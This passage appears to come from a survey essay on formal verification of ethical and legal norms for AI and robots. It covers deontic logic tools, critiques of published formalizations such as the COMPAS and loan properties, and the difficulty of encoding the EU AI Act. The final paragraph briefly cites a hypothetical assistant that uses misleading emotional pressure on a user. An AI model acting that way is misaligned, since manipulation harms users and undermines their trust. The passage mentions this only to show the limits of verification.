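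A second tool, which examines all the rules together, finds a worse fault. The rules forbid the robot to call for help without the person's assent, which an unconscious person can't give. The fault is in the rules themselves, so even a robot that obeyed them perfectly would leave that person without help. Calinescu and colleagues restrict the ban to people who are responsive, so the robot also needs a way to detect whether someone is.

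Non-specialists may struggle to read the output of these tools, so *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses language models to explain the inconsistencies in ordinary language.

### Deontic labels and operators that do little work

A tool can use deontic vocabulary that its calculation doesn't depend on. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, label the actions of an unmanned aircraft on an airfield as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. Their program replaces each transition that involves a forbidden action with a loop that keeps the aircraft where it is. An ordinary model checker, NuSMV, then checks, for example, whether some path leads to take-off.

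Ghosh and Smith acknowledge that only the forbidden labels affect which transitions remain. The method therefore closely resembles Ågotnes and colleagues' deletion of forbidden transitions, except that it doesn't keep the full model, which is needed to check what happens after a violation. The take-off query took about 60 milliseconds with 3 obstacles and 74 milliseconds with 40. These times are encouraging, but each obstacle adds little to the model, whereas each additional moving vehicle could multiply its size.

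In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya T.V. and Rao (2025) examine COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and a system that approves or rejects loans. They write five properties for each system and use the solver Z3 to test them on recorded decisions. They report that COMPAS fails three properties and the loan system fails two, and conclude that neither system is ethical.

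Several of the formulas don't express the intended rules. One loan property is meant to forbid decisions based on gender. With the meanings that Priya T.V. and Rao assign to its symbols, it is

not P(female → approved).

In standard deontic logic, forbidding "if female, then approved" makes its negation obligatory, so the formula requires every applicant to be female and not approved. Another loan property requires the system to either approve an application or not approve it, which every system necessarily does.

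One of the COMPAS failures has a similar cause. The property is meant to require that assessments not use sensitive attributes. But the symbol for "uses sensitive attributes" is true if the defendant is African-American, and the symbol for "assesses the defendant" is true if the data record that the person reoffended. The formula therefore requires everyone who is not African-American to have reoffended, so its failure gives no information about how COMPAS uses race.

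The operators O and P add little here because the published algorithm declares them to Z3 as functions without axioms. Z3 can treat every statement as obligatory, so a test that only asserts an obligation can't fail. The worked proof that this COMPAS property fails doesn't use O.

The most informative property requires the loan system to give the same decision to applicants with similar incomes and credit scores. The property fails, which is evidence of inconsistent treatment. Priya T.V. and Rao interpret the failure as a gender disparity, although the formula doesn't mention gender. An analyst could run the same comparison without deontic logic. Priya T.V. and Rao make clear that they checked recorded decisions, not the internal workings of either model, and that the results are illustrations rather than findings about deployed systems.

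### Legal wording that resists translation

Deontic logic suits laws because they contain duties, permissions and remedies. In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025) studied the wording of the EU's AI Act and tried to represent parts of it in LogiKEy. Some of it was easy because "shall" usually introduces an obligation, "shall not" a prohibition and "may" a permission. Standard deontic logic was enough for the article on prohibited practices, and a logic of conditional obligation handled selected contrary-to-duty rules.

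Article 20 is harder to formalize. Providers who "consider or have reason to consider" that their high-risk system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". A logic of belief can represent "consider", but a provider who ignores many complaints may have reason to consider the system faulty without believing that it is. "As appropriate" is also difficult, because a provider can meet an obligation to do one of four things by doing any of them, including the least suitable.

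To make the article fit Chisholm's puzzle, Lawniczak and Benzmüller add a rule that a provider whose system conforms "must not" take corrective action. The passage they quote contains no such ban, and they accept that "need not" might be a better reading. Under "must not", a provider who withdrew a conforming system as a precaution would break the law.

Duties of different agents were also hard to represent. If an organisation that certifies AI systems stops meeting its own requirements, Article 36 places the resulting duty on the authority that oversees it. The researchers tried a "seeing to it that" logic that includes time and obligation. Isabelle proved most of its axioms, but Nitpick found no model, presumably because every model of the logic is infinite. Nitpick therefore couldn't confirm that the encoding was consistent. The researchers also tried adding agents to the logic of conditional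 obligation. One version was too restrictive, and a more flexible one handled contrary-to-duty rules poorly.

Their experiments have not yet covered beliefs, time, exceptions or vague terms, and the Act often combines these. It bans the police from using real-time biometric identification in public places unless the use is "strictly necessary" for certain purposes. Fuzzy logic, which they suggest for vague terms, would give "strictly necessary" a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Somebody would still have to choose that number and decide how high it must be for the exception to apply.

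Translating even "unless" into logic takes care. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a care robot that must open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, in which case it must not. A further exception requires it to open them if the user is highly distressed. Some earlier translations treated "unless" as "or", but "the robot opens the curtains or the user is undressed" is true even when the robot opens them in front of an undressed user. The translation has to state what each exception requires and which one takes priority.

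### Evidence for a regulator

A counterexample is the most useful result for an assessor because she can test it on the product. In one design for the care robot, Calinescu and colleagues found a run in which someone fell while the robot was fetching ingredients. The robot finished part of that task first and called for support after five minutes instead of four. An assessor could stage the same events with the real robot. If the robot is late again, she has confirmed the fault, even if the model is wrong in other ways.

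A positive result is harder to use. Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health*, wrote constraints for a system that would infer people's mental health from their financial data. They linked some of these to the AI Act's article on data governance. They gave the constraints to the Z3 solver as facts, then added violations one at a time, such as collecting data without valid consent. Z3 found a contradiction every time.

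Z3 had to reject each added scenario because it contradicted a constraint that Z3 already treated as true. Z3 also found a situation that satisfied all the constraints, but Adedeji and colleagues describe it as vacuous because the system collected and used no data. A separate test confirmed that the constraints allow data collection when all the conditions are met. An assessor could conclude that the rules are consistent and don't ban the system outright, but she would have no evidence that any actual system complies. Adedeji and colleagues call for tests with real data.

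To rely on a positive result, she would need more than the word "verified":

- the legal clause behind each formula, and the reasons for translating it that way
- the model, with evidence that it matches the product
- the assumptions about other people, sensors and the environment
- the files and tool versions needed to repeat the check
- a deliberately faulty design that fails the same check

The last item would expose formulas that are true by definition, such as a rule against crashing in a model that marks every crash as forbidden.

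AI systems now write very large computer-checked proofs, so the labour involved is a weaker reason than it used to be to avoid theorem proving for hybrid systems or legal rules. The assessor doesn't have to trust the AI, because a separate program checks every step of the proof. But that program checks only that the conclusion follows from the model and the rules. Drechsler and Plump give the example of an assistant that uses misleading emotional pressure on a user. If the description of the situation wrongly classifies this as non-manipulative, formally correct reasoning can still approve it.
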